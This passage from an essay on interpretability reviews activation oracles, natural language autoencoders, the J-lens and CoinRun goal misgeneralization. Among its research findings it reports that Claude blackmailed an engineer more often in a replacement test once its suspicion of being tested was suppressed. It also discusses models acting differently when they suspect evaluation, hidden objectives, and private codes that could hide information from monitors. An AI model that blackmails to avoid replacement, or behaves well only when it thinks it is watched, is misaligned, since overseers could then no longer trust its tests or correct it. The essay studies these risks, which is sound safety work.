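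In a later essay, *Introspective Interpretability*, Belinda Li proposes a version of the privileged-access test that would deal with this problem by also giving the rival explainer access to the target's inputs and outputs, so that it can run the same simulations. Llama had no such access. If it could have asked Qwen each question with and without the hint, it would presumably have got nearly all of them right.

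*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) offers somewhat better evidence of privileged access. It tests whether a model's explanations of its answers help other models predict what it will do. A model's own explanations helped more than explanations written by models from different families, even stronger ones. The explanations were ordinary text, and the predicting models also came from other families, so similar activations can't have helped them read the explanations. Some of the advantage may come from a model seeing its own written reasoning, but the Gemma 3 models, which don't reason in writing first, also had the advantage. But the comparison was only with unrelated models, so a closely related model might have explained the answers just as well.

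An advantage in explaining a model is useful even if it comes from the explainer's similarity to that model. With 0.8% of the training data, Llama reached 71% to 89% of its final scores at explaining itself, while Qwen reached 24% to 66% of its final scores at explaining Llama. This is good evidence that a copy of a model can learn to explain it from little training data, though it only weakly supports the claim that a model has access to its own states that nothing else can have.

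### Asking questions about an activation

Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2026), in *LatentQA*, trained a model to answer open-ended questions about another model's activations, so a researcher can ask for something more specific than what a feature stands for. To get training answers, they used conversations with a known property. For instance, if a chatbot was instructed to talk about quantum mechanics, the right answer to a question about its topic is "quantum mechanics".

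Anthropic's *Activation Oracles* extends this to a wider range of training tasks. In one test, the target was a model trained to play Taboo, giving hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle could extract the word from the target's activations.

Oracles are less reliable when nobody knows the answer in advance. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* found that publicly released oracles often gave answers too vague to be wrong, and confidently made things up when asked for detail. Many apparent successes came from "text inversion", in which the oracle recovers the words near the activation and paraphrases them. This reveals the text the target model was processing, which the researcher already knew. *Building Better Activation Oracles* reports modest improvements from training data that makes this shortcut less useful.

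Asking an oracle a specific question, such as whether a model thinks its user is Russian, gives it a plausible answer that it may simply confirm. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles and found that simple rewordings of a question changed the scores by up to 10 percentage points. Their main method avoids both problems by asking no specific question.

### From an activation to text and back

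A natural language autoencoder consists of two language models, both made from the target. The first, the verbaliser, turns an activation into text, and the second, the reconstructor, turns the text back into an activation. Training repeats three steps:

1. The verbaliser receives an activation in place of one word of its prompt and writes a description of a few short paragraphs.
2. The reconstructor, which has only the target's layers up to the one the activation came from, reads the description and produces a list of numbers.
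3. The training algorithm adjusts the reconstructor to bring its numbers closer to the original activation, and rewards the verbaliser for descriptions that led to a close match.

Both are trying to reduce the same loss:

L = average of |h − R(z)|²

Here h is the activation, z is the description, and R(z) is the activation that the reconstructor builds from it. The researchers report success as the fraction of variance explained:

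FVE = 1 − L / (average of |h − h̄|²)

Here h̄ is the average activation, so the denominator is the error from always guessing the average. If that error were 1.0 and the reconstructor's were 0.3, the FVE would be 0.7. A perfect reconstruction would score 1.

The loss doesn't require the description to be true, or even readable. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues started from plain copies of the target, the verbaliser wrote nonsense, and in some early runs the text was garbled even as the FVE rose. They therefore gave the verbaliser and reconstructor a warm start by training them on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, which read passages that stopped partway through and summarised what a language model would be "thinking about" at that point. This brought the FVE to between 0.3 and 0.4, and the main training raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8. The main training included a penalty to stop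 the verbaliser drifting too far from its initial style.

In its warm start, the verbaliser learned to write about a model's thoughts by imitating summaries in which another model guessed at them. So if a readout says that Claude "suspects" something, the word may come from those summaries and not from the activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the summaries introduce unknown biases.

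### Changing a rabbit into a mouse

If a readout is right about what an activation represents, editing the readout should suggest a way to change the model's behaviour. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this on Claude Opus 4.6 with a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Claude's second line ended in "rabbit", and the readout at the line break already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout the readout, along with "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran both versions through the reconstructor and took the difference:

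Δ = R(edited) − R(original)

Then they scaled Δ and added it to Claude's activation at the line break. This worked about half the time, producing endings such as "like a ferocious mouse". Some of the other results were strange, including "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

The edited readout contained the word "mouse", so Δ might just have made Claude more likely to write it. A second experiment avoids this problem. Claude's instructions included a formula that rewarded even numbers, but the user asked for an odd one. Claude nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. When the researchers edited the readouts so that even numbers were penalised, and steered Claude with the difference, it gave odd numbers much more often, although the edit contained no request for them. The original behaviour was fragile, since small changes to the prompt could also reverse it.

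Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that the readout captured what Claude believed about the situation. Šekrst and Geld, in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, suggest the weaker interpretation that the difference between the two reconstructions may carry the content of the edit, and that Claude may respond to it much as it would to a prompt saying that even numbers are penalised. They seem right to me about what the experiment can establish. It is good evidence that the reconstructor can turn words into effective steering, but weaker evidence that the original readout correctly described a belief.

 

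The best support for the readouts came from the training data, where researchers confirmed a specific prediction that could easily have been false. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. Russian appeared in the readouts long before the answer began, and in one case before the only obvious cue, the word "vodka". The model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". The readouts led them to guess that some training examples paired a message translated into English with an answer left in its original language, and they later found such examples.

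### Wrong names, right subject

Readouts often contain false claims about the text the model is reading. When Claude read a passage about Korean historical records, for example, the readout mentioned the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a source the passage never named. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked many such claims and found some patterns:

- Claims about the general subject were true more often than claims about names, quotations and other details.
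- Claims that recurred in the readouts for several nearby words were more likely to be true.
- Deleting a true claim usually made the reconstruction worse than deleting a false one did, but this was too noisy to be much use for checking a single claim.

In Claude, the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) repeated the training on three open models and found that unsupported claims became more common as reconstruction improved. It also tested four autoencoders that Anthropic had released for open models, and more than 75% of the claims in their readouts were unsupported or contradicted by the text. One passage gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the readout from a Qwen model contained "Kristopher Ellis" and "Tracy Ellzell".

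A judge that saw only these readouts could still correctly answer simple questions about the passage, such as its topic or tense, about 79% to 86% of the time. The readout about the singer got his name wrong but correctly indicated that the passage was giving a name.

Some of these errors may be less serious than they look. A claim can be false of the text but true of the activation, because a model predicting the next words of a passage on Korean records could well be representing the title of a famous record that the passage doesn't mention. The reverse is also possible, since an activation needn't retain everything in the text. So checking a readout against the passage only indirectly tests whether it describes the model's state. Claims about what the model believes or intends can't be checked even this way, and nobody knows whether the same patterns hold for them.

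### Suspecting a test without saying so

Claims about what a model believes matter most when the model may be behaving well because it thinks someone is testing it. In the safety test that produced the readout about a "constructed scenario", Claude learned that an engineer called Kyle was about to have it replaced and was having an affair, but it didn't blackmail him.

To check such readouts more systematically, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sampled 50 positions from each response. They counted a response as aware if a grader found awareness of being tested in any of the 50 readouts. Then they tried three manipulations that should change how strongly Claude suspects a test:

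1. They compared tests with real use. The share of aware responses was above 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those Claude never voiced any suspicion. Only 2 of 50 transcripts of real coding work counted as aware, and both were conversations about designing evaluations.
2. They steered Claude with a direction made by comparing a prompt that says the model is being tested with a similar prompt that doesn't. On all six evaluations they tried, adding the direction raised measured awareness and subtracting it lowered it.
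3. They had Claude rewrite the prompts of 11 evaluations to make them more realistic. A formal chemistry question, for instance, became a casual message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab. Measured awareness fell or stayed the same on all 11, although several of the differences were small enough to be noise.

Šekrst and Geld accept that some state in Claude tracks the difference between tests and real use, but they argue that it needn't be a belief about being tested. A state that tracked artificial-looking prompts, or the format of well-known benchmarks, would respond to all three manipulations in the same way.

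Some of the readouts that the researchers counted as showing awareness of being tested support this objection. One was "Thinking through a complex GPQA-style question", which refers to a set of difficult science questions. A model can recognise that kind of question without believing that anyone is testing it, just as a tutor can recognise an exam question a student has brought along. Another readout, "this is a safety evaluation context", is closer to what the researchers were looking for.

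The steering experiment is also inconclusive. Its direction came from a prompt about testing, so adding it could make the readouts mention testing regardless of Claude's normal state during an evaluation. Subtracting it is more informative, because that reduced signs of awareness that had appeared without steering. But the direction could also partly represent artificiality, and subtracting that might have the same effect.

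This is the disjunction problem again, and more comparisons between ordinary tests and ordinary use won't solve it. Researchers would need cases where the two explanations predict different results. One is a real student pasting in an exam question, which looks artificial but isn't a test of the model. Another is a test that uses a genuine user's message, with a note elsewhere in the conversation revealing that it is a test. If the readouts mentioned testing in the second case but not the first, that would be good evidence against the simpler explanation. The evidence would be stronger if the same state also made Claude behave more cautiously.

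The measurement is useful even if Šekrst and Geld are right. A model that can tell artificial prompts from real ones could behave differently on the two without thinking about tests. Developers who want their tests to predict behaviour in real use need to know if a model is doing either.

A readout that doesn't mention testing is poor evidence that a model doesn't suspect a test. On the blackmail evaluation as a whole, Claude voiced suspicion more often than the readouts revealed it. The researchers sampled only 50 positions from responses thousands of words long, but even the readouts right beside the voiced suspicion didn't mention it, so in those cases Claude's own words were the better source.

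### Picking out a state without describing it

A description can lead the reconstructor to the right activation and still be wrong about it. In *Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles*, Chalnev (2026) independently developed a similar method and tested it on Qwen3-8B. He turned 1,000 activations into text and back, and 95.7% of the results were closer to their own original than to any of the other 999.

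The descriptions were much less accurate than this suggests. For a word problem in which Alice gives apples to Bob, one description was of Sarah giving away marbles. Even with the wrong name and objects, that is enough to distinguish the activation from 999 others if none of them comes from a passage about a girl giving away countable things.

Chalnev points out that the training rewards any text that puts the reconstructor into a similar state, and that quoting the original passage would do this very well. If the verbaliser recovers enough of a maths problem from the activation, it could also solve the problem itself and report the answer, even if the target had not solved it. The verbaliser can also miss information that the activation contains. For simple sums, a probe could read the first digit of the answer from Qwen's activation with 100% accuracy on problems of medium difficulty, but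 the descriptions mostly gave numbers like 5, 10 and 12 whatever the problem was.

Šekrst and Geld separate the part of a description that identifies a state from the part that explains what the state does. Suppose a readout describes a state as active on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and as the model deciding to soften bad news. The first part may be enough for the reconstructor to recover the state. If so, changing the second part to "the model is estimating the reader's social class" might hardly affect the reconstruction score.

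Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested the reconstructor of a released autoencoder for a Qwen model. The reconstructor scored an activation's own description above descriptions from other conversations in all 320 comparisons. When the alternative was the same description with one claim made false, such as "copyright" in place of "trademark", it scored the original higher only 60.2% of the time. The margin of error included 50%, the rate expected from guessing.

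However, Denamganaï assumed that the original descriptions were true. Lek and colleagues found that about 93% of the claims from Anthropic's released autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B were unsupported or contradicted, so many of these comparisons may have been between two false descriptions. The result is still good evidence that single details have little effect on the reconstructor's output, but it is less clear how well the reconstructor distinguishes true details from false ones.

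Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, found a similar insensitivity by changing specific claims one at a time. Only about 2% of the changes made the reconstruction noticeably worse. This figure is a lower bound, because the method also missed most cases of a topic known to be in the activation.

In small artificial models, Dingeto found that the verbaliser and reconstructor developed private codes, in which a false statement conveyed something else to the reconstructor. A separately trained reconstructor could not use these codes. The larger autoencoders have shown little sign of them so far. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could paraphrase Claude's readouts or translate them into French with only a small loss in reconstruction, which would be unlikely if much of the information were in a code.

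### Repairs proposed in 2026

The simplest proposal is to change how researchers present the results and keep the training as it is. Šekrst and Geld want researchers to separate claims that identify a state from claims about what it does, and to mark the second kind as hypotheses until someone has tested them. The rabbit experiment suggests a way to test them. Researchers could edit a claim and see whether the reconstruction changes. If it doesn't, the reconstruction score doesn't support the claim. If it does, they can steer the model with the difference between the two reconstructions and check whether its behaviour changes as the claim predicts.

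Denamganaï proposes adding a second training goal that rewards descriptions for separating true accounts from similar false ones. This addresses the problem directly, but someone has to supply the true accounts. That is easy for a passage about trademarks, whereas a true account of a model's intentions requires the knowledge that the autoencoder was supposed to provide.

Lek and colleagues instead give the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation and reward descriptions that help to remove the noise, a method called Flow-NLA. In the usual method, the reconstructor makes a single best guess at the activation, so descriptions aren't rewarded for information that leaves that guess unchanged. Suppose an activation could point north, south, east or west with equal probability. Learning that it points either north or south rules out half the possibilities, but the average of the remaining two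 is still zero, so the best guess stays the same. In Flow-NLA, if the noisy copy points roughly north-east, "north or south" is useful because it makes north the most likely direction.

On three open models, Flow-NLA kept most of the gains in useful information and reduced false claims. The share of unsupported or contradicted claims fell from 78% to 61% for Gemma, from 84% to 72% for Qwen, and from 81% to 73% for Apertus, though most claims still failed the check.

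Dingeto's proposal, RECAP, trains the target model to keep chosen facts in its activations easy for small added classifiers to read. Researchers can then check a readout against an independent probe. In a small pretrained model, the probe scored a true claim above a false one 96% of the time, compared with 82% without RECAP. The probe also kept working when an adversary rewrote descriptions to lie while keeping the reconstruction score high. The main limitation is that somebody has to choose the facts in advance and know the right answers during training. RECAP could help check claims about what a document contains, but it's hard to see how to apply it to a goal the developers don't know about.

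### Label or self-report?

A verbaliser's descriptions of Claude's activations are labels rather than self-reports. Researchers take an activation from Claude and give it to the verbaliser to describe, without asking Claude anything. The verbaliser started as a copy of Claude but has since been trained into a different model. The feature descriptions from Li and colleagues' explainers, which learned them from existing labels, are also labels.

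The line between interpretability tools and self-reports is not perfectly sharp. Belinda Li places explainers on a scale from separate tools, such as sparse autoencoders, to models that report directly on themselves, with copies of the target model in between. Some philosophers would also question the contrast with human self-reports. Peter Carruthers argues that people learn what they believe by interpreting themselves, using the same ability they use to understand others. Šekrst and Geld describe the verbaliser as a machine version of this idea. If Carruthers is right, a readout can be both an interpretation and a self-report.

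But a readout also lacks the commitment that comes with a sincere report. If a verbaliser writes that Claude intends to finish a task, Claude has not committed itself to finishing it. Šekrst and Geld point out that we believe someone who says cilantro tastes like soap to them because people are usually reliable about such things. Nobody has established that verbalisers are reliable about what a model believes or wants.

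Treating readouts as labels has one clear advantage for safety. A model that wanted to hide something could lie when asked, but training rewards the verbaliser for helping to rebuild the activation, not for hiding information. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that the verbaliser may therefore be honest where the target model would not be. This is plausible, and readouts have helped in audits of a model with a deliberately hidden objective, but even honest readouts can be wrong.

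Agreement between the two models is also weaker evidence because they share most of what they learned in training, including how people and chatbots usually describe a mind. Both might call a state "suspicion" for the same bad reason. A probe or intervention that doesn't depend on either model's choice of words would be a more independent check.

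## The J-space: states labelled by what the model is disposed to say

A verbaliser's words may come from its own training rather than from the activation it describes. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, doesn't use a verbaliser. It labels a state with the words that the state makes the original model more likely to say. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) introduced the method in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* and used it to find the soccer and rugby patterns in Claude.

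### How the lens works

Suppose you changed one activation very slightly, at one layer and one position in a text. The change would pass through the remaining layers and alter the model's final activations, at that position and at later ones. For a small enough change, the effect is proportional to the change, and a table of numbers called a Jacobian gives the proportions. The lens uses these tables in three steps:

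1. Researchers run about 1,000 short passages through the model and calculate the table for each layer at many positions.
2. They average the tables, which leaves one table, J, for each layer.
3. To read an activation, they multiply it by J, turn the result into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and list the tokens with the highest scores.

In symbols:

J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

scores = W_U · norm(J · h)

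Here h is the activation at the chosen layer, h_final is the activation at the last layer, and ∂h_final / ∂h is the Jacobian. As in vocabulary projection, norm rescales the result and the unembedding matrix W_U turns it into token scores.

The averaging removes effects specific to one text, so J describes what an activation generally disposes the model to say, now or later. Without J, the formula becomes an older method called the logit lens, which reads a middle layer as if it were in the same format as the last layer. This works fairly well in late layers but often produces noise in earlier ones.

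When Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", it answered 8. The word "spider" appeared in the J-lens readout at the middle layers, although it was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", Claude answered 6.

Each token in the vocabulary has its own direction, called a J-lens vector. There are more of these vectors than there are numbers in an activation, so a mixture of enough of them could reproduce practically any activation. The J-space is the set of activations that only a few of them can produce:

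x = c₁v₁ + c₂v₂ + … + cₖvₖ, where no c is negative

Each v is a J-lens vector, each c is its strength, and k is usually 25 or less. An activation's J-space component is the mixture of this kind closest to it, and the rest lies outside the J-space. This resembles a sparse autoencoder's decomposition, except that every direction already has a word attached.

### Agreement by construction

A J-lens vector gets the label "rugby" because, on average, it makes the model more likely to say "rugby". This guarantees some agreement between the label and the model's words, so that agreement is weaker evidence for the label than agreement between two independent methods would be.

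The guarantee holds only on average, and being disposed to say a word is not the same as reporting a thought. In one experiment, Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude to choose between outcomes such as better animal welfare and cheaper food, then wrote the start of its answer so that it picked the option it had rejected. "BUT" appeared strongly in the J-lens readout, yet Claude went on to argue for the rejected option in 88% of cases.

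The lens measures something close to a model's readiness to say a word. Readiness to say "ant" doesn't explain why Claude answered "6" when "spider" was replaced with "ant". The state also seems to have affected which animal's legs another part of the network counted. Similarly, replacing "France" with "China" changed Claude's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. These effects aren't built into the label, so they are better evidence for it than the word alone. The label would need no further support if the strong version of first-person authority were right that content consists in the speaker's readiness to say a word.

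However, the swaps often failed. Gurnee and colleagues got the intended answer in 76 of 192 trials across countries, months, animals and numbers. Country swaps worked in 42 of 48 trials, and number swaps worked in none.

### The small part of a concept that reaches the report

To find out whether the J-space matters more for reports than other activity does, the researchers made concept vectors by the method used in concept injection. They split each vector into a J-space component, made from 16 J-lens vectors, and a remainder. The J-space component accounted for a median of only 6–7% of the concept vector's variance, which is a measure of its size. (A separate measurement, of Claude's activations as a whole, found that J-lens vectors never explained more than 10% of the variance beyond what random directions could.)

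They then repeated the soccer and rugby experiment with each part, across 14 categories, after scaling the parts to the same size.

| Vectors swapped | New item reached the model's five likeliest answers |
| --- | --- |
| J-lens vectors | 88% |
| J-space components of concept vectors | 59% |
| Remainders of concept vectors | 5% |

The scaling favours the J-space component, which starts out much smaller and is scaled up more. But when the researchers injected each part and asked Claude whether it noticed a thought, the remainder produced few correct reports even at several times the strength. They also repeated the swaps with the relevant J-space activity held at its normal level, so the remainder could not introduce the new concept there indirectly. The remainder's effect fell to zero. This is strong evidence that Claude's reports of these concepts depend on a small part of the states that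 represent them.

The remainder mattered more for reasoning, though still less than the J-space component. On 90 questions like the one about the spider, swapping the J-space component of the unspoken concept changed the answer as intended 61% of the time, and swapping the remainder did so 28% of the time. When the J-space was held steady, swapping the remainder had the intended effect 6% of the time.

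### Writing in Spanish, answering about French

Gurnee and colleagues next looked for tasks where Claude uses the same information without the J-space. They gave Claude eight passages whose language was obvious but never named. For a Spanish passage, they replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space while Claude read the question that followed.

Claude then said that the passage was in French. When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, it answered Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez, and it gave "Bonjour" instead of "Hola" as the word for "hello". But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish, and it could still tell when someone had inserted a French sentence into the Spanish.

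The word "Spanish" appeared in the J-lens readout about equally often in all these tasks, including those the swap didn't affect. So a correct label in the J-space does not show that the model is using that state for its current task. The swap covered only the question, though, so Claude could have picked up the language again from the passage.

A second experiment is less open to that objection. Claude continued a passage with lines of a fixed width, which requires tracking how many characters are in each line. It broke its lines in about the right place, but no numbers appeared in the J-lens readout. Swapping counts in the forties for counts in the sixties at every position did not affect the line breaks. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers appeared, and the same swap changed Claude's answer from 46 to 65.

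### States with no report to compare

Gurnee and colleagues measured the share of sparse autoencoder features that aligned closely with a few J-lens vectors. Excluding features that mainly produce the next word, this share peaked at about 15%. Many of the other features represented details of syntax and formatting, such as the first digit of a page range in a citation. These results suggest that most of a model's states may have no self-report that could confirm or contradict a label. If Claude denied tracking that digit, for example, the denial would be very weak evidence against the feature's label.

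Asking a model about a state can also change what there is to report. The question about line length put a number into the J-space that was not there during ordinary writing. Claude's answer could be correct about the line without describing the state that determines where the line breaks. Haiku's account of carrying the 1 may have gone wrong in a similar way, if Haiku used one set of states to do the addition and another to explain it.

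States outside the J-space can still have content that a labeller could identify. In a comment on the research, Viswanath describes combining the J-space component of one concept's vector with the remainder of another's and injecting the result into Llama 70B. The model named only the first concept, while a natural language autoencoder named both. This is evidence that a label can be right about something the model cannot report, although the test used artificial vectors.

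Looking only at the J-space can also give a false picture of the rest of the model's activity. When researchers told Claude to imagine that some JavaScript code was Python, "python" rose sharply in the J-lens readout. A probe for Python that excluded the J-space barely changed, though it responded strongly to real Python code. Someone who saw only the readout might conclude that Claude had mistaken the JavaScript for Python, when it was only imagining this as instructed.

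### Single words and rough approximations

This does not mean that 93% of a concept is unreportable. Variance does not measure the number of states, and *J-Space* (2026), an explanatory article on Hugging Face, points out that variance does not translate directly into an amount of information either. The lens may also miss states that the model could report.

The most obvious limitation is that each vector stands for a single token. "Blackmail" may appear only as "black", and a concept with no short name may not appear at all. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong, Huang and Wang, 2026) tries to fix this by using the first token as a clue. The model proposes complete phrases, such as "black hole", and the method scores each one against the original activation. Across 2,400 prompts on each of five open models, it ranked the right phrase in the top ten 36.6% of the time on average,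 compared with 21.7% for an extension proposed by Gurnee and colleagues. When Gong and colleagues added the right phrase to the candidates, the rate rose to between 80% and 99%, so the main difficulty was getting the model to propose it.

A list of words also leaves out how the concepts fit together, so it can't distinguish "kill humans" from "don't kill humans".

The lens is only approximate even for single words. It replaces the later layers with one averaged table, and its readouts from roughly the first third of the network are mostly noise. The failed number swaps could mean that Claude handles small numbers outside the J-space, or that the vectors for number words don't match the states it uses. The edge of the J-space is also partly a choice, since researchers pick k. Viswanath found that reportability changed smoothly as the J-space grew.

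Outside researchers have reproduced some of the results. *J-Space* reports a test of a version of the spider prompt on Gemma 3 4B, in which "spiders" reached the top of the J-lens readout several layers before the logit lens showed anything similar. The test used only one prompt and did not include a swap. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, by Neel Nanda, who leads a language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, includes an independent replication of some findings on an open model. The review is one of three in Anthropic's collection of invited commentaries. Nanda writes that the evidence persuaded him that models have some kind of "cognitive space" for intermediate results. He expects the lens to be useful, for example for generating hypotheses about a model's odd behaviour, but limited.

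### Is it like the workspace in a brain?

The "global workspace" in the paper's title comes from a theory of consciousness in which specialised systems do most of the brain's work unconsciously, and information becomes conscious when it enters a workspace that many of those systems can use. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped develop the theory, call the discovery of the J-space a landmark. They think the J-space meets one of their two requirements for a conscious machine, that information be available for many uses, and shows early signs of the other, self-monitoring. They also list large differences between Claude and people, including Claude's lack of a body, lasting memories of events, and the loops that sustain activity in the brain.

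Self-monitoring, where a model represents its own states, gives it more to base a self-report on. Researchers told Claude not to think about something, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, while copying a sentence. The concept usually appeared in the J-lens readout anyway, along with "damn" in 82% of trials and words beginning with "fail" in 93%. Neither appeared when Claude was told to think about the concept. This might be the sort of state about another state that Singh and colleagues were looking for. But the researchers haven't shown that the failure itself caused these words, and the instruction alone could have.

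In another test, suggested by Dehaene and Naccache, Claude read a sentence that implied France by mentioning croissants and the Louvre, then had to name a country the sentence was *not* describing. Removing the implied country's vector from the early part of the J-space made Claude about five times as likely to name that country by mistake, but hardly affected its ability to name the country when asked to. So a state whose label means "disposed to say France" can also help the model avoid saying "France".

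The neuroscientist Erik Hoel objects to the whole comparison in *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall of consciousness research*, where he calls the J-space an unfalsifiable way to track consciousness. *Anthropic's Global Workvibes Theory* quotes him as saying that the researchers dropped most requirements for a workspace except those that naturally accompany reportability. He is right that finding reportable contents in the J-space is unsurprising, because the researchers built it from what the model is disposed to say. The spider and line-length results are harder to dismiss as unsurprising, because building the J-space this way did not guarantee them.

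### Reading the J-space in safety tests

The evidence from natural language autoencoders left it unclear whether Claude's apparent suspicion of being tested affected its behaviour. Gurnee and colleagues provide better evidence from a similar blackmail test on Sonnet 4.5, in which they removed the J-lens vectors for words such as "fake", "fictional" and "simulation". The share of responses in which Claude wrote that the scenario was a test fell from 71% to 3%, and the number of blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 out of 180. The states labelled with those words had evidently prevented some bad behaviour. But "fake" and "fictional" describe an artificial-looking prompt at least as well as they describe a test, so the experiment doesn't show which of the two the states were about.

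Training a model's reports can also change the states behind its behaviour. The researchers interrupted Claude Haiku 4.5 during tasks with questions such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?" and trained it only on its answers. Then, without asking it to reflect, they had it summarise work in which an agent had faked a software bug. Its average dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07, on a scale from 0 to 1. Removing J-lens vectors for words related to ethics and reflection raised the score to 0.22. This gives some support to the idea that giving a report can help make it true, at least when developers train the model to give it.

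Gurnee and colleagues found words related to a hidden objective in the J-space of a model that had one, but they don't claim that monitoring the J-space would catch every bad plan. They warn that a harmful behaviour could become so well practised that it bypasses the J-space, as counting characters does. The model might then sincerely deny having the goal behind the behaviour, and its J-space might contain nothing that contradicts the denial.

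## The CoinRun agent: what was its goal before the coin moved?

Even if we read a model's states correctly, two different goals may still fit everything it has done so far. The best-known example is an agent trained on CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained the agent by reinforcement learning. In this method, a network acts by trial and error, and an algorithm makes the actions that led to reward more likely. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin, which also ended the level. The agent trained for 200 million time steps on 100,000 levels with different layouts. The coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall.

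The researchers then put the coin in random places that the agent could reach. The agent still handled enemies and obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. This is called goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills after a distribution shift but appears to pursue a different goal from the one it was rewarded for.

An agent that ignores coins will still run into many of them. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, while a script that only moved and jumped to the right got it in 55.50%. The small difference may only mean the agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

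Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels made agents much more likely to go for it. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah and colleagues spread the coins over the rightmost 20% of each level, and their agent learned to find coins anywhere. So this kind of network can learn to seek coins, but in the original levels, going for the coin and going to the end earned the same reward.

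### Four answers

There are at least four answers to what the agent's goal was before anyone moved the coin:

- The coin. The reward was for reaching it, so when the agent later ran past coins, it was making a mistake.
- The right-hand end. The coin only happened to be there.
- Either one. Reaching a coin or reaching the end would have satisfied its goal.
- No settled fact. Nothing about the agent at that point made its goal one of these and not another.

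The experiment counts against "either one". An agent with that goal should take a nearby coin, because that is quicker than running to the end, but this agent usually ran past it.

An agent that went to "the right-hand end" might have been heading for the wall, for the coin's usual place, or simply to the right. Langosco and colleagues tested this by letting the agent pass through the end wall. It reached the wall 114 times, and went through and kept going right every time. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the agent as going to the coin's "original location", which fits its behaviour in ordinary levels but not in this test.

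The network also contained a critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come and guides the training of the part that chooses moves. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to it. So the network had learned two substitutes for the coin, one reflected in its moves and the other in the critic's estimates, and neither is obviously the agent's real goal.

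### Why more training levels don't help

Langosco and colleagues describe how to infer an agent's goal from its behaviour using Bayes' rule. With two candidate goals, the rule is:

odds after = odds before × P(behaviour | goal is the end) / P(behaviour | goal is the coin)

Suppose the odds start at 1 to 1. On a training level, under either goal, the agent has the same probability of running to the right-hand end, say 0.95. The fraction is 0.95 / 0.95 = 1, so the odds don't change, even after 100,000 such levels.

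Suppose the agent runs past a coin placed halfway along a level. The probability of this might be 0.9 if its goal is the end of the level, and 0.1 if its goal is the coin, since even an agent that seeks coins can miss one. The ratio of these probabilities is 0.9 / 0.1 = 9, so a single level moves the odds from even to 9 to 1 in favor of the end. A second level with the same result would move them to 81 to 1.

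The reward can't separate the two goals on the original levels either, because both earn the same amount. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, call this goal-environment ambiguity, meaning that the same behaviour is best for both goals throughout training. They prove that a training method that doesn't favour any of the equally capable agents may produce one that pursues the wrong goal in other environments. Real training methods do favour some agents, because networks learn some things more easily than others, and moving right was apparently easier to learn than finding the coin. Someone who knew this in advance could reasonably have thought that the agent's goal was more likely to be reaching the end of the level.

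### Settled behaviour and settled meaning

When training stopped, the agent's weights determined how it would behave on new levels. The network had no memory of earlier screens, so the current screen determined the probability of each possible move. The agent was therefore disposed to run past a moved coin before anyone had moved one.

Training can settle a lot that the reward leaves open. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to find objects such as a red cross, with only one object in each maze. They then tested the agents in mazes with two objects and gave each object a score for each agent, so that:

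P(agent chooses A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Scores based on three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the agent's more frequent choice in 89.73% of the remaining pairs. The agents had consistent preferences, although training had never required them to choose between objects. Shape usually mattered more than colour. When an agent trained on two goals that shared a feature, reversing their order could significantly change its preferences.

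The CoinRun agent's settled behaviour doesn't by itself show that its goal was the right-hand end. The agent might run past a coin because it is seeking the end, or because it is seeking the coin and doesn't recognise one that isn't next to a wall. Both descriptions fit the same weights and the same moves, so choosing between them requires a theory of what gives a goal state its meaning.

### Dretske's learning period

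Fred Dretske's theory seems well suited to a trained agent. Dretske (1983) argues in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information* that a state's content is the information it developed to carry during learning. If an animal learns to enter a certain state when it sees a dog, and a fox later triggers that state, the state still means "dog" and the animal has made a mistake. Dretske was explaining beliefs, but we could extend the idea to goals by saying that a goal state means whatever it developed to guide the agent towards during training.

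On Dretske's theory, a state carries a piece of information only if, given the state, that information is certain to be true. The theory can separate two properties that go together by accident. If every ball an animal meets just happens to be plastic, the animal's state can carry the information that a ball is round without carrying the information that it is plastic. But the coin and the end of the level went together because the program that generated the training levels always put the coin there, so any state that guaranteed that the end was ahead also guaranteed that the coin was. The agent's state therefore seems to have carried both pieces of information.

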